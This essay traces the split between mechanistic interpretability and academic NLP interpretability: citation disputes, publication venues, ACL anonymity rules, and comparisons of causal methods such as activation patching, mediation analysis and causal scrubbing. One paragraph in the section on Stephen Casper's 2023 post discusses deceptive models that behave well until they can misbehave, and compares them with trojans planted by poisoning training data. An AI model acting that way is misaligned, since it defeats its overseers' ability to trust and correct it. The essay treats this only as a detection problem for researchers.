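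The list has four levels of priority. *Zoom In*, the Anthropic framework and Anthropic's work on superposition are at the top. The bottom level, "Bonus", includes a survey of methods for interpreting the inner structures of networks and another of "BERTology", the academic study of the language model BERT. Nanda was "pretty meh" about most academic interpretability and rarely found it useful in his work. He recommended skimming the first survey partly to check whether he was being arrogant. He admitted he was "not very familiar with the field" of BERTology.

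Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular tutorials often start their reading on language models in 2021 or 2022. Nanda's *Extremely Opinionated Annotated List* does include several earlier papers on BERT, but a newcomer reading from the top would reach most of them last. In a comment on the LessWrong copy, one reader asked why a survey of inner structures counted as "the rest of interpretability" when it seemed to fit the definition of mechanistic interpretability pretty well. Nanda called this a fair point and said he had "only vaguely skimmed" the survey.

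### Method, motive and meeting place

The community did have a technical aim of its own. According to *What did scheming mech interp mean pre 2023*, a 2026 forum post for newcomers, the phrase originally meant reverse engineering, while "transparency techniques" covered looser work on a model's internals. Some of the best-known projects of 2022 were reverse engineering in this sense. Researchers at Redwood traced how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, correctly predicts "Mary" to complete a sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and John buys milk for someone. By Nanda's count, their circuit had 28 attention heads. Nanda worked out the algorithm that a tiny transformer had learned for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

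The new community differed from existing research more in ambition than in tools. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe its work on language as a direct continuation of that research. This seems right for most of the tools but understates the ambition of trying to recover whole algorithms from weights.

The safety motive was more distinctive, but a reader cannot tell from a circuit diagram whether the researcher was motivated by concern about extinction or an interest in grammar.

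The groups probably stayed apart mainly because they had different entry routes and meeting places, which could separate them without anyone rejecting the academic literature. A physicist could join MATS, learn from Nanda's guides, win a safety grant and post results on the Alignment Forum without meeting anyone from BlackboxNLP.

ROME intervened on a language model's activations to find where the model recalled facts, which is mechanistic interpretability in the narrow technical sense. Yonatan Belinkov, who co-wrote the paper, was a founder of BlackboxNLP.

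## 2023: Complaints about missing citations and separate venues

In February 2023, Stephen Casper, an MIT doctoral student working on interpretability for AI safety, published a forum post accusing his own community of neglecting outside research. He wrote that safety researchers had reinvented, reframed or renamed several lines of work that already existed. Casper was criticizing everyone in AI safety who did interpretability research, a slightly larger group than the mechanistic community, but his main example was circuits. He thanked Olah and Nanda, among others, for discussions and comments.

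### An insider's charge

Casper had often heard people in the community advise junior researchers to dive into projects rather than focus much on the literature. He agreed that nothing replaces working on a project, but he thought the advice was likely to create blind spots. He had also heard colleagues distinguish mechanistic interpretability from what they called, a little scornfully, "traditional interpretability". Casper was recalling conversations, so his account can't establish how common the advice was.

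His other evidence was a count of the subsections in *Toward Transparent AI*, a 2022 survey of methods for interpreting the inner structures of networks, written by Casper, Tilman Räuker and two colleagues. Of its 21 subsections on methods and findings, one was about circuits, and only four drew in significant part on work from the safety community. The count is rough, because it depends on how the survey divided the material and gives minor topics the same weight as major ones. Still, someone who read only about circuits would have missed most of what the survey covers. Nanda put the survey in the bottom tier of his reading list, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* later adopted its broader term, "inner interpretability", and treated mechanistic interpretability as one approach within it.

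Casper's most ambitious example concerned how researchers find circuits. They guess what algorithm the network runs and then test the guess. Casper thought the testing might be manageable, but the guessing amounts to writing a program that explains the network's behaviour. Computer scientists had long worked on automating this, under the names program synthesis and program induction, and their textbooks explained why the methods fail on large problems. If researchers work from the network's structure instead of its behaviour, the task resembles translating between programming languages, which is hard even for languages people can read, such as Python and Java.

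Circuit researchers had avoided the difficulty by guessing by hand, on tasks simple enough that a person could easily have written the program. Casper did not expect this to work for the harmful behaviour of a highly intelligent system. He wanted the community to automate the guessing and start from existing work, such as methods that extract decision trees from networks or turn networks into symbolic graphs. He admitted that these had not scaled well either.

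Other examples were about names. Deep learning researchers had been writing about "entangled" representations since at least 2012, while the safety community wrote about "polysemantic" neurons and "superposition". Casper thought the two vocabularies described the same problem and had isolated a generation of researchers from one another. He also objected to the name "contrast consistent search", which a 2022 safety paper gave to a way of training a classifier on a model's activations. He would have called it contrastive probing. The paper used the word "probe" but did not engage with the literature on probes. Casper acknowledged that Anthropic's later discussion of related work was much more thorough than that in *Zoom In*.

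Casper treated deceptive AI as a similar case. Safety researchers worry about a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave. Security researchers study trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model, usually by tampering with its training data. He saw detecting and fixing deception as almost the same technical problem as detecting and fixing trojans. He didn't call this a major blind spot, since many safety researchers already knew about the connection.

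### What his readers answered

Several readers agreed with Casper and added examples. One saw the same problem in safety research on learning human values from behaviour. Another thought that the forum's members knew little about causality beyond a 2008 textbook by Judea Pearl. That claim led to a similar but smaller argument about Scott Garrabrant's mathematical framework for causality. Defenders of the framework replied that Garrabrant knew Pearl's work and had built on it, and that the academic survey said to cover the same material posed the problem without solving it.

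The most thorough objection came from a reader who saw nothing wrong with two groups using different names for the same idea. The reader wrote that this happens all the time and that people can generally remember both names. Each group brings a slightly different perspective, and these may combine well. Even if two ideas are formally identical, separate names can help keep different interpretations of them apart. The reader also recalled a running joke in academia that somebody will always complain that you didn't cite their favourite work. The reader argued that, with hindsight, you can find an earlier paper with basically the same idea as almost any paper, but it is much rarer for the earlier one to contain the same technical work. The reader doubted that any paper on entanglement had made the same points as Anthropic's with very similar experiments.

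When Casper replied, the reader pressed the point, arguing that most of his evidence was consistent with either a research community having several vocabularies, which is normal, or a group wasting effort because it doesn't talk to anyone else, which is a problem. To show wasted effort, the reader said, Casper would have to name a result that someone had claimed as new and the earlier paper that already contained it.

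Someone else strongly downvoted the post because it dismissed reinvention too quickly. People don't see every consequence of what they know, and they don't learn from all the evidence they receive, so a new description of an old idea can be a useful shortcut. Working something out from scratch also teaches a general method that looking up the answer doesn't.

Commenters also objected to the individual comparisons. One thought it far too strong to call circuit research a reinvention of program synthesis, and pointed out that toy problems have often led to theories that solved real ones. Another thought trojans were a poor model for deception. A trojan detector can look for behaviour that changes wildly when a certain cue appears, but a deceptive model may not behave very differently, and whether we call it deceptive depends partly on how it reasoned.

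Casper had praised causal scrubbing, a method for testing a proposed circuit. A commenter asked why its developers had not engaged with closely related research by Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts. One of the developers replied that they had known about that research well before they wrote their post and considered it different in important ways, but had forgotten to cite it and hoped to correct this in a forthcoming paper.

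So a missing citation does not prove that the authors hadn't read the earlier work. Either way, someone who learned about causal scrubbing from the forum post would not have found out that Geiger's work existed. The omission was eventually pointed out, as it would have been in peer review, but in the comments on a different post.

Casper accepted the joke about citations. He replied that *Zoom In* had started a line of research that caused confusion and redundant work, and that missing references were only part of the problem. He said the difference in terminology had confused and limited him personally. He said disentanglement research had produced several useful methods for making networks easier to interpret from the start, and he thought the safety community had produced none. He asked what anybody had gained from having separate literatures on superposition and entanglement. He agreed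 that reframing can be productive but said it can also be bad, and he didn't think it had been good in these cases. He did not object to toy problems in principle, but after six years of work on circuits he saw no clear trend towards competitive engineering.

The request for a specific earlier paper was fair, and Casper's post had already partly met it. For example, he traced an Anthropic technique, which makes neurons compete with one another, to earlier uses of the same idea, including one in a famous 2012 image classifier. Such examples show that a paper's account of related work was incomplete. Showing that its authors wasted their time is much harder, because that depends on what they would have done if they had read more.

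### Complaints from NLP

Later in 2023, academics were making similar complaints on social media. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected some of their posts and printed them with permission.

Belinkov's complaint is the easiest to match to a paper, because he tagged two of its authors, Andy Zou and Dan Hendrycks. The paper describes a method they called representation engineering, which reads and controls a language model through directions in its activations. Belinkov welcomed the paper as "important work" on fairness and safety, but wrote that it failed "to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, that work included direct precedents and improved baselines.

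At least one critic on the safety community's forums had a related objection. *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering*, a response to the blogger's enthusiastic account of the paper, points out that training a linear classifier on activations is a very well-known technique. As far as the critic could tell, the one experiment comparing such a classifier with the new method found that the classifier worked just as well for reading what a model represents, but the critic thought the comparison was confusingly described and did not want to rely on it much.

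The targets of the other complaints are less certain:

- Shauli Ravfogel wrote that many claims in an unnamed post "were published in the past", apart from the part about an autoencoder, which he suspected was unnecessary for many of the findings. The post did not acknowledge much of the earlier work, and Ravfogel added that this was "not atypical". His description would fit several reports on sparse autoencoders from that year.
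- Yoav Artzi was reminded of an example in a 2014 paper by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg. He granted that current models probably did the thing much better, "but the ability is likely not new".
- Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".
- Michael Saxon blamed an unnamed failure on the many people studying language models who "don't meaningfully engage" with ACL literature.

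These posts make different points. Ravfogel made a plain accusation about credit. Artzi was writing about what models can do, and someone can wrongly call an ability new without having copied anybody's method. Andreas's joke says "we", so it may have been aimed at his own field as much as at newcomers. Saphra and Wiegreffe chose the posts to illustrate a clash, and the posts are too few to show how many NLP researchers felt the same way. But some of the people complaining were well placed to know the literature. Belinkov helped organise BlackboxNLP that year, and Ravfogel was on its programme committee.

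Other complaints concerned work outside NLP. A pseudonymous poster thought Anthropic was making a mistake by not better connecting its interpretability research to compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering signals from few measurements. The poster wrote that engaging academics who had spent years on such topics would be far more valuable than engaging people who post on LessWrong. In 2024, Tim Davidson found it exciting and concerning to watch the mechanistic community "rediscover manifolds", which are curved geometric shapes, and recommended a paper that would let people skip some steps.

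A commenter on a later forum essay made a harsher complaint on behalf of explainable AI, asking why histories of the subject leave out research on explainable AI unless its authors belong to the community around LessWrong. The commenter wrote that Olah had coined "mechanistic interpretability" to get away from methods with fundamental weaknesses, yet mechanistic methods kept failing in exactly the same ways. The commenter was not surprised by the disappointing results of sparse autoencoders, and thought there should have been more discussion of how long people took to point them out. The essay had recommended learning from neuroscience, but the commenter thought it would be even easier to read more widely on explainable machine learning and on methods for discovering causes, where many people had already discussed the same problems.

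This comment goes further than most of the complaints from NLP. Belinkov wanted Zou and his colleagues to cite earlier work, while this commenter thought that ignoring earlier work had led people to repeat its mistakes. If so, the missing citations harmed the research. But a method can fail for reasons earlier critics didn't foresee, so the commenter would need to show which published warning applied to which failure.

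### An invitation and a panel

Mechanistic researchers who wanted to publish with the NLP community could submit to its existing venues. In a 2023 post that began "We are interested!", Belinkov pointed out that BlackboxNLP had been the largest workshop in NLP for several years and that all the main NLP conferences had an interpretability track. He asked people to submit their work to these venues for review. He wrote that even those who disagreed with other approaches to interpretability would help the community grow by taking part in common conferences.

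Nanda was already trying to reach academics, but mainly those in machine learning. He wrote in 2023 that he was refining his work on modular addition "to better fit academic interests and language" and submitting it to a peer-reviewed venue. He said this took a lot of effort but hoped it would interest academic communities in the field. The paper appeared that year at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences. Wiegreffe's slides for the 2024 BlackboxNLP talk mark ICLR 2023 as the first time an academic conference published work under the name "mechanistic interpretability".

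ICLR made sense for a paper about arithmetic, which is of no special interest to people who study language. Redwood's paper on how GPT-2 Small completes an English sentence also went to ICLR, though it would have suited the ACL's interpretability track. Saphra and Wiegreffe say the mechanistic community generally preferred machine learning conferences and its own workshops.

The sixth BlackboxNLP workshop, held in Singapore on 7 December 2023, addressed the disagreement directly. Its proceedings list "mechanistic interpretability and reverse engineering of neural computations" among the workshop's topics. Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg had one of the eight oral presentations. They used linear probes, a popular tool among NLP researchers, to study how a small model trained on Othello moves represents the board. Antoine Bosselut, a professor at EPFL in Switzerland, gave an invited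 talk called "From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Reasoning". The programme also scheduled an hour-long panel on mechanistic interpretability after the closing remarks and awards.

The organisers had invited mechanistic researchers to join the panel to bridge the gap between the communities. When the panel discussed this divide, Nanda conceded that his community's new interest in peer-reviewed conferences had not extended to the specialised NLP venues, which had similar aims and methods. He was presumably describing the community as a whole, since he had presented a paper at the same workshop that morning.

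The invitation doesn't seem to have changed much at first. Almost a year later, Wiegreffe still wrote in slides for the next edition that members of the mechanistic community "rarely attend" ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, "despite outreach".

### Peer review and the anonymity period

Each community had a reasonable case for its own way of publishing. A forum post can appear as soon as it is ready, and anyone can criticise it the next day, as readers of Casper's post did, while a paper at an ACL conference takes months. But nobody has to check a forum post for missing citations, and the people most likely to notice them may never see the post.

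The ACL's rules require authors to credit any work that influenced them, however it was published. Authors must also cite all the relevant refereed publications, but reviewers may excuse them for not knowing about unpublished work, especially if it is recent or few people have cited it. Reviewers could therefore mark down a mechanistic researcher's paper for ignoring ten years of probing studies, but if an NLP researcher missed a relevant post on the Alignment Forum, they should mention it without penalising the paper. This policy is sensible for an academic society, since nobody can keep up with everything online, but it meant that the mechanistic community's findings from 2021 and 2022 had a weaker claim to citation for as long as they stayed on blogs.

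Another ACL rule made its conferences less attractive to people who liked to publish quickly. From 2018, the ACL enforced an anonymity period, which began one month before a submission deadline and lasted until authors heard the decision. During that time, they could not post or update a non-refereed version of the paper under their own names, on a preprint server or anywhere else online.

Suppose the deadline was 15 June. A researcher who finished a paper on 10 May could post it that day and still submit it, though the ACL asked authors not to publicise it further during the anonymity period. A researcher who finished on 1 June had to choose between posting the paper at once and submitting it to the conference. Submitting meant holding the paper back until the review ended, perhaps while somebody else posted a similar result. The rule was especially ill-suited to a community that shared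 its findings as it went along.

The rule existed because reviewers who know who wrote a paper may judge the name instead of the work. *The Double Bind* (Pranav, Storks and Lauscher, 2026) found evidence of this in about 1,900 ACL reviews. Reviewers who knew the authors gave scores 0.43 standard deviations higher to papers from the institutions that publish most, but not to papers from other institutions. Their reviews were also of lower quality.

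Saxon's complaint was partly about this rule. In the same post, he asked for policies that did not "drive out" early-career researchers by making it harder for them to share and publicise their work than for their peers at the big machine learning and vision conferences. So at least one critic thought the ACL was partly responsible for the neglect of its literature. Some researchers whom Pranav and colleagues interviewed in 2025 agreed with him about the effects. One lecturer said the policy had slowed the progress of junior researchers. A graduate student noted that people at well-resourced institutions could get around it by finishing a month early.

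Soon after the Singapore panel, the ACL announced that it would drop the anonymity period, starting with the 15 February 2024 deadline. Papers still had to be anonymous when submitted, but ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the ACL's conferences, told authors that they could post and discuss versions under their own names at any time. It said it would give priority to reviews by people who did not know who the authors were.

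Authors responded quickly to the change. Pranav and colleagues checked 46,923 papers from ACL venues and counted those already on a preprint server at submission. The share rose from 19.9% in 2023 to 39.3% in 2024 and 47.8% in 2025. It had been rising before the change, and the researchers could not observe what would have happened otherwise, but the near doubling within a year suggests that the old rule had discouraged authors from posting preprints before submission.

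Saphra and Wiegreffe say that the rule discouraged mechanistic researchers from submitting to NLP venues. It can explain only part of their absence, because BlackboxNLP's 2023 instructions let authors submit papers "without any restrictions on when they were posted". Anyone put off by the ACL's main conferences could still have submitted to the workshop that specialised in their subject. The rule also didn't stop people from reading ACL papers, which are free online.

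### What NLP researchers cite and use

The complaints assume that interpretability research at ACL venues was worth reading. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam et al., 2024) tested something close to this assumption by measuring how much such research influences the rest of NLP. The paper was responding to a different criticism, that interpretability findings rarely help people who build models.

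Mosbach and colleagues began with every paper from 2018 to 2023 at the ACL's annual conference and at EMNLP, the other leading NLP conference. They then used Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, to add every paper that cited these or was cited by them. The resulting graph had 185,384 papers, with a link for each citation. They knew which track each of the original conference papers had been submitted to, and 477 belonged to interpretability and analysis. For the rest, they trained a classifier to predict the track from the title and abstract. It was mediocre at telling all the tracks apart, but on two extra sets of labelled papers it recognised interpretability work with 78% and 88% accuracy.

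A few famous papers can dominate a simple average of citations, so Mosbach and colleagues used a measure called the citation success index. If *a* is a random paper from group *A*, *b* is a random paper from group *B* in the same year, and *c* is the number of citations, then

CSI(*A*, *B*) = P(*c*(*a*) > *c*(*b*))

Suppose that three papers in group *A* have 2, 3 and 40 citations, and three in group *B* have 1, 5 and 6. The average for *A* is 15, almost four times the average of 4 for *B*, but the paper from *A* has more citations in only five of the nine possible pairs, so the index is 5/9, or about 56%. The index would be the same if the paper with 40 citations had only 7.

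A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper, and only the tracks on ethics and large language models scored higher that year. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the track, though other tracks also got many of their citations from outside. Mosbach and colleagues also measured how well papers connect the field by calculating how often each paper lay on the shortest citation path between two others. The typical interpretability paper ranked second on this measure, behind the typical paper on large language models.

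For a view beyond citations, they surveyed 138 people between March and June 2024, of whom 61% did not work on interpretability. All but five of the 138 considered the research important. The respondents reported these effects on their own work:

| Effect of interpretability research | Work on it themselves | Do not work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives them research ideas | 91% | 60% |
| Changes their view of what models can and cannot do | 77% | 65% |
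| Helps them explain their own results | 64% | 59% |

Most respondents thought that without interpretability findings, progress in NLP over the previous five years would have been slower but not impossible. Those who worked on interpretability, or read a lot of it, rated its effect on progress lower than the others did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that these respondents may know the field better, or that outsiders mostly see the best papers. When asked what was missing, a quarter of those who answered mentioned a big picture or a unified understanding. Others wanted findings that people could act on.

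The sample probably overrepresents people who cared about interpretability, because Mosbach and colleagues advertised the survey through their own networks, social media and mailing lists. It also included only five full professors, while PhD students made up 41% of respondents.

The researchers also read the titles and abstracts of 456 papers from outside interpretability that, according to Semantic Scholar, drew heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. Over a third of these proposed a new method. But among the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, 28 did not draw heavily on any interpretability work. People who built well-known models and datasets often cited interpretability research without depending on it.

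This is good evidence that interpretability at the ACL was a substantial part of NLP by 2023, with readers well beyond its own specialists. Anyone new to language model research who found nothing worth reading there probably hadn't searched thoroughly. Influence also seems to have run in the other direction. Respondents named some blog posts and papers from outside the usual NLP venues among the work that had influenced them, and Mosbach and colleagues cite Anthropic's description of the residual stream as an example of a new way to think about models.

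But the study does not measure how often the mechanistic and NLP communities cite each other. Mosbach and colleagues sorted papers by topic, which put both communities' work in the same category, so a mechanistic paper citing a probing study counts the same as one probing study citing another. Their starting set of papers also left out BlackboxNLP, the machine learning conferences, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Anthropic's website.

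Another problem is that the graph included papers from outside the two conferences only if they cited a conference paper or were cited in one. It would therefore omit a mechanistic paper that neither cited this literature nor was cited in it, which is the kind of paper Belinkov and Saxon were complaining about. Testing their complaint would require sorting authors by community, perhaps with Saphra and Wiegreffe's rule, and counting the references in each direction among papers on the same question.

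## Were the causal methods new? Patching, mediation and causal abstraction

One reader of Casper's post asked for a result that someone had claimed as new and the earlier paper that already contained it. Methods that change a network's activations are a good place to look for such a case, because anyone can compare two methods step by step. These methods are also especially important to the mechanistic community, since research that is mechanistic in the narrow technical sense has to establish causes.

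### Activation patching

GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To measure how strongly the model favors "Mary" over "John", researchers compare their logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose it is 3 for this prompt and drops to −1 when researchers change the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Researchers call the run on the original prompt the clean run and the run on the changed prompt the corrupted run.

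The gap of 4 points shows that the word mattered, but not which part of the model responded to it. In activation patching, a researcher runs the corrupted sentence again and overwrites one activation, such as the output of a single attention head, with its value from the clean run. The later layers then recalculate as usual. If the logit difference comes out at 2, the patch has restored 3 of the 4 points:

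(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 75%

The researcher then repeats this for each remaining head in the model. The percentages need not add up to 100, because two heads may carry the same information.

### Causal mediation analysis

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) took the method in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* from research on cause and effect. Judea Pearl had described a drug that gives some patients a headache. The aspirin they take for it also affects the disease, so the drug affects the disease directly and also indirectly, through the aspirin, which statisticians call a mediator. Vig and colleagues treated a neuron or an attention head as the mediator.

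A network is easier to study than a patient because a researcher can run it on the same sentence repeatedly and change one thing each time. Doctors can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

The study was about gender bias in GPT-2. In one example, the model continued "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1% of the time. Vig and colleagues divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she" to get a score *y* of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", *y* rose to about 13.1.

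They then defined three effects. In the formulas below, the first word in brackets is the one in the sentence, and the second shows which sentence's run supplied the value of the mediator:

total effect = *y*(man, man) / *y*(nurse, nurse) − 1

direct effect = *y*(man, nurse) / *y*(nurse, nurse) − 1

indirect effect = *y*(nurse, man) / *y*(nurse, nurse) − 1

The total effect here is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the direct effect, Vig and colleagues changed the sentence but held the mediator at its old value. To measure the indirect effect, they changed only the mediator. They averaged each effect over many sentences, 2,873 of them in the neuron experiments.

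They tested attention heads on harder sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where "was caring" would make "she" the nurse and "was screaming" would make "she" the farmer. Changing 10 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and the first six the search selected were in two neighbouring layers. About 4% of the neurons matched the effect of all of them. A copy of the model with random weights showed almost no bias, so the bias came from training.

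Testing neurons one at a time would have understated their combined effect. In GPT-2 Small, the indirect effects of the individual neurons added up to 4.0, but changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Attention heads acted more independently, and the sum of their individual effects was close to their joint effect.

### Where the two calculations coincide

To measure an indirect effect, Vig and colleagues ran the model on one sentence and gave a component the value it had on another. This is activation patching. The nurse sentence takes the place of the corrupted run and the man sentence takes the place of the clean one. Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives

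(*y*(nurse, man) − *y*(nurse, nurse)) / (*y*(man, man) − *y*(nurse, nurse))

which is the patching formula with different labels. In the example with Mary and John, measured in plain differences, the total effect is 4 points, the indirect effect is 3, and the ratio is 75%.

The choice of score makes the two look less alike than they are. Vig and colleagues used a ratio of probabilities, while later researchers mostly used the logit difference, which is the logarithm of that ratio. On the logarithmic scale, the nurse sentence scores about −2.0 and the man sentence about 2.6. The percentages agree exactly only if both calculations use the same score on the same pair of sentences, and they can differ again when averaged over many pairs. Vig and colleagues also differed slightly in what they replaced in attention heads, swapping only the proportions in which a head attends to earlier words.

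Mediation analysis also includes the direct effect, which the patch above does not measure. Suppose a researcher runs the clean sentence but holds the head at its corrupted value, and the logit difference is 0. That is 1 point above the corrupted run, so the direct effect is 1. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total of 4 in this example. They need not do so in a network, though Vig and colleagues found that they roughly did for the most important heads in GPT-2 Small.

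### From facts to names

Meng and colleagues used the same kind of experiment to locate facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), the paper that introduced ROME, and called it causal tracing. For the prompt "The capital of Canada is", they added random noise to the model's representation of "Canada" so that it no longer predicted "Ottawa", then restored clean activations to see which ones brought the answer back. The decisive activations were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Edits to the model's facts also worked best there, which they took as confirmation.

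*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes causal tracing as "essentially causal mediation analysis" of a transformer's internal states. This description is fair, since the main change was corrupting the run with noise instead of a second sentence. The conclusions about facts are less secure than the method. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that many traces lack the pattern Meng and colleagues described. It also reports that an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome changed only the link between those particular words, and often failed to carry over to synonyms or the reversed statement.

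Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) changed the method more in *Interpretability in the Wild*, the Redwood study of how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

When a researcher patches a head in the ordinary way, the change spreads by every available route. A head in layer 7 might affect the answer directly or by way of a head in layer 9. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to isolate one route:

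1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again with one head's output taken from the three-name version and every other head frozen at its original value. Record what a chosen later component would now receive.
3. Run the original sentence once more, change only what that later component receives, and measure the logit difference.

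Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. The heads with the strongest direct effect on the answer, called "name movers", attend to a name and copy it. Heads one to three layers earlier stop the name movers from attending to the repeated name, and even earlier heads detect the repetition. So the model finds the names, rules out the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other.

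The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes (Nanda counted 28). To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced every other head's activations with averages from the three-name sentences. The circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference.

The circuit did badly on a harder test, which checked whether it included everything the model uses for the task. If it did, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should reduce the performance of both equally. This was roughly true for heads chosen at random, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left the two as much as 3.09 points apart, on a task where the whole model scores 3.56. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three main name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over.

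Wang and colleagues understood the circuit well enough to make the model err. Because the model rules out repeated names, they added a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, and the model then ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time. Adding a sentence about John instead reduced the error rate slightly, to 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

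Vig and colleagues had identified which heads mattered and looked at what a few of them attended to. Wang and colleagues made a real advance by tracing how the heads work together. But Vig and colleagues had already suggested studying "path-specific effects" as the next step, a topic Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl had published on in 2005. Path patching is one way to study them in a transformer. The map of the circuit was new, and the task is still a common test case, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

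### Interchange interventions

A group at Stanford was swapping activations at about the same time as Vig and colleagues, but for a different purpose. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) studied how a BERT-based model judges whether one sentence follows from another. If someone owns a poodle, it follows that they own a dog. Negation reverses this, so if someone doesn't own a dog, it follows that they don't own a poodle. The group wanted to know whether the model had learned this rule as an algorithm, and concluded that it had, at least partially.

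In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned this into a general method and explained it with an addition example. Suppose a network receives three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and outputs their sum. A person might add *a* and *b* first and then add *c*. To test whether the network does the same, a researcher guesses where it stores *a* + *b*, runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and replaces the activations there with those from a source input, (4, 5, 6). Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. If the guess is right, the network should now output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

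Other contents would give other answers:

| What the network stores at that place | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that it uses | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| *a* alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| *b* alone | 1 + 5 + 3 = 9 |
| *a* + *b* | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |

The researcher can't distinguish *a* from *b* with a single swap, so they have to try many pairs of inputs. With whole numbers from 0 to 9, there are a thousand inputs and a million pairs. Suppose the network gives the predicted answer for every pair, and also passes the same test for the place that stores *c*. Then the two-step algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, which means changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network.

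Finding information with a probe does not establish that the network uses it. Geiger and colleagues built a small network in which a probe finds information that plays no part in the answer.

An interchange intervention and an activation patch make the same change to a network, but researchers use the results differently. A patching study measures how far the output moves, such as 75% of the way back to its original value. An interchange intervention tests whether the output moves to the value that a particular algorithm predicts. This test is more demanding, and the researcher needs to have an algorithm in mind to run it.

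Geiger and colleagues applied the method to sentences with many words like "every", "no" and "not". Their BERT model judged 88% of the hardest cases correctly, and the swaps showed that its internal steps partly followed a known logical procedure. An older kind of network got 46% right and showed no such structure. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas also used the method in 2021, to look for representations of meaning in language models.

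The researcher also needs a rule for translating activations into the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) warns that without further restrictions these translations "may be highly entangled" and reveal little about how the network behaves.

Geiger's group later argued that its theory covered much of the field. *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023) treats mediation analysis, circuit explanations and the explainable AI tool LIME as special cases. The group then retitled the paper *Causal Abstraction: A Theoretical Foundation for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). In the journal version, Geiger (2025) and his co-authors add path patching, causal scrubbing, sparse autoencoders and steering to the list. One mathematical language can therefore describe all these methods, but this is weak evidence that any of them was a reinvention, because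 a language broad enough to include LIME can describe methods that have little in common in practice.

### Causal scrubbing

Researchers had been checking proposed circuits with ad hoc methods. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 forum post by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, proposed one test for nearly all such hypotheses. The researcher diagrams the network's supposed algorithm and marks which part of the network performs each step. The test then replaces activations with those from other inputs wherever this should be harmless if the diagram is right.

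The hypothesis about the adding network is that one place stores *a* + *b* and another stores *c*. If the network runs on (1, 2, 3), the activations at the first place should be interchangeable with those from any input whose first two numbers add up to 3, such as (0, 3, 9). The activations at the second should be interchangeable with those from any input that ends in 3, such as (7, 5, 3). Causal scrubbing makes both swaps at once, and the output should still be 6. It also replaces the activations in parts of the network that are irrelevant under the hypothesis with activations from random inputs.

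The procedure starts at the output and works backward, choosing new inputs at each step. If one component feeds two later ones, each can receive a copy of its output computed from a different input. In one experiment, a single run combined activations from up to 51 inputs.

That experiment tested an explanation of how a small model checks whether brackets are balanced. The explanation preserved 72% of the model's performance when Chan and colleagues tested all its claims together. A simple account of induction heads preserved only 35%. The researchers raised this to 86% by changing the hypothesis, for instance by letting the heads match three tokens in a row instead of one. One of the developers later admitted being unsure what such percentages mean.

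Chan and colleagues said that their method, causal scrubbing, differed from causal tracing in two ways. Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about the whole network, whereas causal tracing looks for a path that contributes to a behaviour. Causal scrubbing also uses the network's own activations on other inputs, while causal tracing uses random noise, which can push activations outside their normal range or be too weak to matter. For similar reasons, they objected to setting activations to zero or to an average.

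The second difference separates causal scrubbing from ROME, but not from the 2020 work. Vig and colleagues had already used activations from a run on another sentence, and so had Geiger.

A reader raised the resemblance to the Stanford work in the comments, and someone replied that causal scrubbing was "a pretty different algorithm" for a related problem. Another reader compared the two in detail and thought they differed in the "implementation of fundamentally the same idea". In the Stanford method, a swap may change the variables of the proposed algorithm, and the researcher checks that the output changes to match. In the adding example, it should change to 12. In causal scrubbing, the researcher makes only swaps that leave those variables unchanged, and checks that the output is still 6. Causal scrubbing also involves making many swaps at once, while the Stanford researchers had apparently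 made one at a time.

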